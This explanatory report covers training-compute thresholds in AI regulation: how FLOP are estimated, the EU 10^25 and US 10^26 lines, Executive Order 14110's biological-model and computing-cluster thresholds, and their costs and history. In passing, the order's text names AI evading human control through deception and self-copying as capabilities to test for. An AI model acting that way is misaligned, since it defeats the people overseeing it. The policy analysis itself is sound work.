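# Training-compute thresholds in frontier AI law: where the lines were set, what they were meant to catch and what they caught

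## What training compute is and how laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. A training-compute threshold is the amount above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. The United States set the first such threshold in an executive order in October 2023, at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that, and California, New York and Illinois later enacted the 10^26 threshold as state law. Lawmakers wanted to identify the few models that might be capable enough to cause large-scale harm, using a number that developers can calculate in advance.

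### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are both total numbers of operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. A second week would double the total without changing the speed.

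For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers cut text. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to shift each parameter so that the prediction improves. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. Hence the rule of thumb:

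training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. This is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

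The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give this formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, the parameter count in the formula would be 50 billion.

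A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak achieved. The Commission accepts either method, allows estimates made before training ends, and tolerates an error of 30% of the reported figure. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little because the largest runs grow severalfold each year. That seems right for models far above a threshold, but less so for models close to one. Deciding which computation to include is harder, and the laws differ on it.

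### The size of 10^26

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and Meta got about 400 trillion from each, or 41% of the peak. At that rate (4 × 10^14 per second), 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 145 days if nothing broke, though Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty processors alone. Five months is still a practical length for a training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

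The cost of 10^26 operations depends on chip rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October 2026 price per chip-hour at $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and at a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. At those prices, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million or $245 million. This covers the computation for the final run but not salaries or experiments. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate was $70 million, but they assumed $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their total also implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip, far more than Meta achieved. At Meta's rate, the run would cost about $125 million if chips rented for $1.80 an hour.

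The table below applies Meta's speed and the $2.74 price to both lines and to four models. The figures for GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and PaLM (Google, 2022) come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, is an estimate. The table shows what the same computation would cost on H100s rented in October 2026. The developers paid different prices, in some cases for other chips.

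| | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | Time on 20,000 chips | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.2 million | 11 hours | $0.6 million |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 million | 3.6 days | $5 million |
| EU line | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 14 days | $19 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | 55 days | $72 million |
| US line | 10^26 | 69 million | 145 days | $190 million |
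| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | 2 years | $950 million |

A developer would use far more than 20,000 H100s to train Grok 4. The largest data center on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it were used to train one model at Meta's efficiency, it would perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

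### Compute and capability

Training compute is useful to regulators because it is related to what a model can do. The connection comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. A model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, provided that developers divide the extra compute sensibly between parameters and data. More parameters let a model store more patterns, more tokens give it more patterns to learn, and both require more operations. Meta used scaling laws to plan Llama 3.1 405B. Its engineers trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best model size at each budget and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then built. The engineers also forecast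 the finished model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, using older Llama 2 models to help convert loss into accuracy. The forecast was only slightly low, though the final run used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run.

Lower loss does not translate smoothly into greater capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a finer measure. That may be right, but people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

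Developers have responded to the scaling laws by spending more on training. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Its longer series, which covers many kinds of AI models since 2010, shows growth of 4.4 times a year, mostly from increased spending. The American threshold is ten times the European one, a gap that fivefold annual growth covers in about 17 months. At that rate, new models will soon exceed a threshold set above every existing one.

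### Compute as a filter

Training compute appeals to regulators partly because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, since they have to plan a run of this size in detail before paying for it. Capability tests can't be done until there is a model to test, which is too late for a law that requires companies to notify the government before a training run or to guard a model against theft during training.

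Outsiders can partly check a developer's training compute figure. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm the figure without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. If a developer owns its data centers, a regulator has no cloud company to ask. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats checking a declared figure and discovering an undeclared run as separate problems. The remedies it discusses include comparing the hardware count with the parameter count, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

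A compute threshold is also hard to avoid without sacrificing capability. A company can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little, but using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse. Better algorithms can offset this loss because they reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

Training compute also tracks cost, so a law that starts at 10^26 FLOP does not apply to a university or start-up without $190 million for a single run. How well a threshold protects small developers depends on how high it is and how old it is. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which should let more companies afford to reach any fixed threshold. But rental prices do not always fall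 as chips improve. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices rose 40% in the first part of 2026, as demand exceeded supply.

However, Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and a FLOP count measures neither. Some small models are dangerous too. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents.

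The link between compute and risk may also be weakening. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any change in it to be gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim again, wrote that capability had become less correlated with pre-training compute (the compute used in the main, initial training run). They pointed to models that give better results by reasoning for longer when in use, and to training on data generated by other models. They still thought compute was the best proxy available before deployment, and recommended using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, which is less demanding than tracking a fixed level of capability over the years.

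A common recommendation is therefore to use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and to base developers' obligations on tests of the models themselves. Other fields of law use thresholds in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union, although the number of users is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is.

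### Three legal uses

Laws differ in what they require when a model exceeds the compute threshold. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required a company developing a model with more than 10^26 training operations to tell the government about the training, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require companies to run such tests or to hold a model back. Heim and Koessler interpret it as still pushing companies towards testing, since a company with no results to report would look irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

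The EU's AI Act uses its line as a rebuttable presumption, meaning a conclusion that stands unless someone shows otherwise. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the provider argues that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission agrees, those duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its number of users. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls under the presumption, but the American order would not have required a report on it.

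Compute is one condition among several in the state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the line at 10^26 operations, but the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework in California, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A start-up with less revenue therefore avoids those duties even if it trains a model above 10^26 operations. So does a company with billions in revenue whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the resulting model is.

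## 2023: Executive Order 14110 draws a line above existing models

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in a policy paper in July 2023, about four months before President Biden signed the executive order that made it a legal threshold. The paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), proposed rules for "frontier AI models", which it defined as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some of its 24 authors were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have had to follow such rules. Not every author endorsed every claim, and one of them, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, published a paper against compute thresholds a year later.

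### The proposals of July 2023

Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulation has to begin during development, partly because it is hard to know what a model can do. Particular abilities can appear suddenly, and users keep finding new ones after release. For instance, users found that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. Users also find ways around safeguards, and a model can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals its parameters. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any general model of mid-2023 was dangerous in their sense. But they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be, though they did not say when it would arrive.

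The paper suggests training compute as a first filter for finding such models. The main text proposes starting with models above "some very large amount" of compute. A footnote adds that this could mean more than any model had used so far, and that 10^26 operations would qualify. Under the two options in an appendix, a regulator could treat every foundation model above 10^26 as potentially dangerous, or exempt every model below it and decide about the rest by other means. The authors wanted a clear exemption mainly for small and academic developers, because they expected a training run of this size to cost about $100 million, which such developers could not afford.

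They did not firmly recommend either version, and they saw problems with any fixed number. To account for improving algorithms, they considered a threshold that falls by formula as new models score better on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. They also worried that a developer could openly release a model just under the threshold and that someone else could then train it further. To address this, they suggested minimal requirements on open release starting one or two orders of magnitude lower (10^25 or 10^24 for a 10^26 threshold). The executive order included neither remedy.

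Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development by its aim of advancing capabilities. In practice this could mean any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use, so the line would move as models grew. The scheme also assumed that highly capable models would still need large resources. If millions of people could afford to train one, the authors wrote, it might make more sense to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses.

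Meanwhile, on July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including a commitment to test their systems' security before release. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a definition that would move as the frontier advanced. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists the models this excluded: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed that a new model would also be excluded if it was only as good as GPT-4.

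A second set of commitments in September set a different threshold. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A company behind the industry leaders therefore took on duties for its next model even if that model was less powerful than GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

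### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defines dual-use foundation models as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

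A company can't easily tell before training whether a model will fit this description. Section 4.2(b) therefore instructed Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, and set provisional ones to apply until it did. For general models, the provisional condition was training with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations matters because chips can also do arithmetic on whole numbers, and a threshold in FLOP alone would miss a training run that used it. Heim and Koessler recommend similarly neutral wording to the EU, whose law counts only floating-point operations. The order also set lower provisional thresholds for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and for computing clusters.

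Companies had to report current and planned training runs and explain how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and possessed the model's weights (its parameters) and how the weights were secured. Red-team tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. Until NIST did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few named subjects, including whether the model made it easier to acquire biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

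In section 4.2(c), Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce decided which models those were, the test was again 10^26 operations, combined with a minimum cluster size. The legal basis for this section was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law better known for sanctions.

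Biden based the order's requirements for American developers on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. One provision lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. This probably explains why the order required only reports. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed supervisory authorities and licenses for frontier models, but a power to collect information would be a weak basis for a licensing system.

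### When a model should have crossed the threshold

The largest models of 2023 were trained with well under 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

How soon a model would cross the threshold depended on how fast training compute was growing. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, the time from GPT-4 to 10^26 is:

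years = ln(10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25)) ÷ ln(g) ≈ 1.56 ÷ ln(g)

Training compute would take 13.5 months to grow from GPT-4's level to the threshold at fourfold annual growth, and 11.6 months at fivefold. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the first model above the threshold should have come out in March or April 2024, about five months after Biden signed the order. The estimate of GPT-4's compute may be wrong, but if the model used 50% more, the date would be only about three months earlier.

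Reports would have been due earlier, because the order covered plans for training as well as training itself. A run large enough to cross the threshold takes about five months on 20,000 H100 chips, so if the trend had held, a developer with that many chips would already have been training the first such model when Biden signed the order. The threshold was above every publicly available model, but companies may already have been working on models that exceeded it.

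In fact, models took longer to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 operations as of July 2024. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that no publicly available model had reached that level, although some companies had probably started to build one. GPT-4 was 18 months old by then, so the training compute of the largest public models must have grown less than about 2.8-fold a year since its release.

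Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. That is about 24 times GPT-4's compute in 28 months, which brought average growth back up to 3.9-fold a year, close to the long-run trend. If these estimates are right, the first public model above the threshold arrived between September 2024 and July 2025, at least five months later than the simple calculation suggests.

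Cost may partly explain the delay. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) calculated that 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million on rented H100s, or $104 million after an allowance for bugs and cluster failures. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that very few American companies had spent that much on a single run by March 2024. The calculation assumes a low rental price of $2 an hour and 8-bit arithmetic. Using 16-bit arithmetic would have cost more, because H100s perform it about half as fast.

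### Reasons for setting the threshold above existing models

Neither the order nor the rule that Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to formalize the reporting system explains the choice of 10^26. Commerce did explain why it wanted reports. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most powerful models, how reliable they were, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and what an enemy might do with them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, said that the rule would help the government keep pace with new developments in AI. None of these reasons requires a threshold above GPT-4, since reports on GPT-4 itself would have served the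 same purpose.

Officials came closer to explaining the number when they defended it against critics. ABC News reports that the people who wrote the rules saw it as an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from a more powerful next generation. Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill used the same number, argued that it excluded many models already known to be unable to cause critical harm. The Commerce Department had to certify that its rule would not burden small businesses, and part of its evidence was that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

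Sparing released models is therefore the reason with the most official support. It also makes practical sense, because a developer can't give advance notice of training it has already finished, and published weights don't need protection from theft.

Other reasons come from commentators or can be inferred from the order's deadlines. One is that the government needed time to prepare. Clark said governments would have to hire people who could interpret test results. The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write its red-teaming guidelines. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for a plan to develop testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of existing capabilities. With a threshold of 10^25, reports on GPT-4 would have arrived long before the guidelines. Even at 10^26, a model that followed the trend would have come out three to five months before the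 guidelines were due. Much of the agencies' extra time came from compute growing more slowly than the trend, which the order's drafters could not have counted on.

Heim and Koessler put more weight on early warning. They distinguish thresholds by whether they catch models below, at or above the current frontier, which in 2024 they placed between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They consider models above the frontier the most important to include, because these may have dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen before. Early notice also gives the government a sense of what is coming. But a threshold above the frontier may miss a dangerous model that already exists.

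They therefore think a regulator who chooses 10^26 should believe that no current model has worrying capabilities, even with the improvements developers make after the main training run. They cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Because these techniques will keep getting better, they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. That would lower 10^26 to 10^25, the European threshold.

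Early warning seems the best argument for the American approach, but it works only while the threshold stays above existing models. Under the order, the Commerce Department was supposed to keep it there by updating it regularly.

Industry acceptance is the most speculative of the reasons, and no official is known to have cited it. Seven leading companies had already made promises limited to models beyond the current frontier. A reporting duty with a similar limit added little to those promises and did not affect the products they were selling. Not everyone in the industry accepted the threshold, however. According to ABC News, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast in 2024 what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. Biden's order would have required the developer to file reports about that model, so Horowitz's objection is stronger against laws that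 restrict what a developer may do.

### The survey, the proposed rule and the revocation

The 90 days ended on January 28, 2024. Two days earlier, Commerce had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo announced the plan at a Stanford event (Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government*, 2024). On January 29, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information (Norman-Diamond, Fox News, 2024).

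The survey was conducted only once, but the order called for continuing reports, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes, the proposal left the order's threshold for models unchanged. Biden had issued that threshold, 10^26, as a stopgap more than ten months earlier.

Under the rule, a company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing such runs would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The rule covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, along with anyone located in the United States. It did not cover foreign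 companies training models abroad. The bureau expected all new respondents together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on the work, roughly equivalent to two and a half full-time employees.

In its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. This range is oddly vague for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. The bureau may have wanted to protect confidential answers, or it may not have known the number. The estimate does not show that any company had trained a model above 10^26, because it also covers companies with large clusters.

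The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024, but is not known to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect reports and removed the 10^26 threshold from federal policy. The Defense Production Act remained in force, however, and Commerce's authority to conduct surveys under it came from an older executive order, so a later administration could probably restart such surveys without new legislation. For now, the federal government has chosen another way to identify advanced models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process in which the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models".

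No report of a particular model above 10^26 is publicly known. Commerce sent its January 2024 survey to companies that were developing potential dual-use models and to companies that were only planning them. The answers it received are confidential under the Defense Production Act unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. Some may well describe planned runs above the threshold, given how close the largest developers were to it, but no public model is known to have reached 10^26 until at least eight months after the survey. Commerce is not known to have collected any other information under the order, and the quarterly reporting system, which was meant to catch such models as they appeared, never began operating.

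## The order's lower lines for biological models and computing clusters

Besides the general threshold of 10^26 operations, Executive Order 14110 had two narrower ones. Companies had to report any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report it, including its location and total computing power. Both thresholds lapsed with the order in January 2025.

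### A threshold for biological data

DNA, RNA and proteins are long chains of a few kinds of building block, which biologists write as strings of letters, using four for DNA and 20 for the amino acids in proteins. Developers can train a model on these strings much as they would on text, for example by hiding part of a sequence and having the model fill it in. The trained model can help predict a protein's shape, estimate what a mutation will do or propose proteins that don't exist in nature. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey from early 2024, estimates that the main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used.

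The order does not explain the choice of 10^23, but the drafters probably chose it because biological models are small. The largest in Epoch AI's survey used about as much compute as GPT-3, so a threshold of 10^26 would have been more than 100 times too high to cover any of them. A model trained only on proteins can also become useful for designing them without the compute that a chatbot needs to learn everything else. The drafters seem to have been unsure how dangerous such models were. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order also commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks.

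A threshold this low does little to spare small developers. At Meta's training efficiency, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 H100 chip-hours, or about $190,000 at October 2026 rental prices, which a university laboratory could afford. The order required reports on models only from "companies", but Commerce's proposed rule defined the term to include academic institutions and research centers.

The order also left unclear whether it covered small models. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model required at least tens of billions of parameters, which few biological models have, but the provisional threshold applied to "any model" above 10^23 operations.

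### What "primarily" leaves unclear

The order does not say how to decide whether training data are "primarily" biological. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with Galactica-120B, a language model that Meta trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on text but also on protein and gene databases. Meta probably would not have had to report the model, because less than half of its training data was biological.

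A larger general model could be trained on far more biological data and still be exempt. Epoch AI notes that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens of data, which could include every known protein sequence. If the 7 billion known sequences average 250 amino acids, and each amino acid is one token, they would make up less than a fifth of the total. Such a model might match or exceed the smaller, specialized models that the order did cover.

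Training in stages makes "primarily" even harder to apply. Suppose a developer took Llama 3.1 405B and trained it further only on protein sequences, using 10^24 operations. The extra training would be ten times the biological threshold, but under 3% of the model's total. The order doesn't specify whether "primarily" applies to that stage or to all of the model's training. It also doesn't mention models of small molecules, so its biological wording would exclude MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that proposed toxic agents.

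### Models above 10^23

Unlike the general threshold, the biological one was below the training compute of the largest existing model from the start. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Its developers finished training it on June 30, 2023, four months before Biden signed the order. More than a dozen models in the survey were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

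Even so, the threshold may not have caught any American model at first, since xTrimoPGLM was Chinese and Galactica was mostly text. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, was clearly above it. The company's launch announcement, *ESM3*, gives the largest version's training compute as more than 10^24 operations, which the company believed was a record for biology. EvolutionaryScale used the model to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of its closest known relative.

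Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. NVIDIA reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Since Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, though it is only approximate for the model's unusual design.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
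|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | about 6 × 10^21 | 0.06 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | just over 10^24 | just over 10 |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The figure for the open version of ESM3, the small model that anyone can download, is calculated from its parameter count and the 771 billion tokens in the training data. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives ESM3 a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but that is for the largest version. The small model would have had to go through the data about 15 times to reach even 10^23.

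The record training compute for biological models grew only about twofold a year from xTrimoPGLM to Evo 2. Epoch AI's 2024 survey had found growth of eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. Villalobos and Atanasov later reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that compute scaled rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. A threshold of 10^23 would therefore probably still cover a fairly small group of models.

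No developer is confirmed to have reported a biological model to the government. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, describe the duty to report such models to Commerce and note that developers later built genomic models above the threshold. EvolutionaryScale promised in its announcement to keep people in government informed about its work, but did not mention a report under the order. Commerce left biological models out of its proposed quarterly system and planned a separate survey for them, but is not known to have sent that survey before the order ended.

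### Compute as a guide to biological risk

Within a family of models, more compute does seem to help. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder protein-design problems.

Comparisons between different kinds of model are less reliable. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialized tools such as AlphaFold. Yet AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is about as useful to biologists. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, the National Academies also treat data availability as a leading indicator of what biological AI can do.

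The compute used to train a model does not show what was in its training data. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences before training. Evo 2 may therefore be less useful for designing a virus than a smaller model whose developers left those sequences in. Anyone with the published weights could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on those sequences, which takes far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning is common in this field. About a fifth of the models in the 2026 survey are adaptations of existing ones.

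Pannu and colleagues recommend testing directly for dangerous capabilities, starting with those that could help someone create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They draw on biologists' experience with lists of regulated pathogens, which are easy to follow but adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security. A compute threshold has much the same weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise bases its risk tiers on a model's potential for misuse, who can access it and how bad the consequences could be.

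However, testing takes more work than counting operations, and only 3% of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey came with a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous capabilities. The 10^23 threshold could have given regulators an easy way to ask the developers of the largest models whether they had done either, but it would have been a poor way to find the most dangerous tools.

### The size of a reportable cluster

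The order's hardware threshold applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be in a single data center, connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the threshold corresponds to:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

At peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, about what Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, it would take 29 days.

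The number of chips needed depends on the kind of arithmetic, which the order does not specify. H100s are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough. Using the 8-bit speed may be the better reading, since the order refers to the theoretical maximum. Chip makers also advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and counting that speed would lower the total to about 25,000. Commerce's proposed rule excluded the sparse figure but did not settle the number format.

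### What a cluster report adds

A company has to build or rent a cluster before training a model on it. Officials would therefore have learned from cluster reports where large training runs could take place, even if no one had declared one. The reporting duty also covered cluster owners that train no models themselves, such as cloud companies.

A cluster's capacity also limits how much undeclared training it could do. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster at the threshold could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for 12 training runs of 10^26 operations each. If developers had declared only one run there, officials could have asked what the cluster did for the other 11 months. There might well have been an innocent explanation, because companies use the same chips for experiments and for running finished models.

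Many important training runs need far less hardware than the order's cluster threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, which had about a sixth of the threshold capacity. About 11,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in nine months, which is about the practical limit for the length of a run. Biological models need even less hardware. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on 2,048 H100s, about 2% of the cluster threshold. At Meta's efficiency, those chips could perform 10^23 operations in a day and a half.

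### Training across several sites

Developers can also avoid cluster reporting by spreading a run over several data centers. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange results, so developers keep them close together on fast links. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's article for the law firm Fenwick, points to Google's DiPaCo and other methods that let separate groups of chips train a model over slower connections. On the 16-bit count, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers would have had no cluster to report, although its total capacity exceeded the threshold.

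Commerce's proposed rule would have partly closed this gap by dropping the condition that the machines be in one data center. It would also have raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some slower clusters. Two sites connected at that speed or faster might have counted as one cluster, but a developer using methods designed for slow connections would still not have been covered. Commerce invited comments on the new figures but gave no reasons for them.

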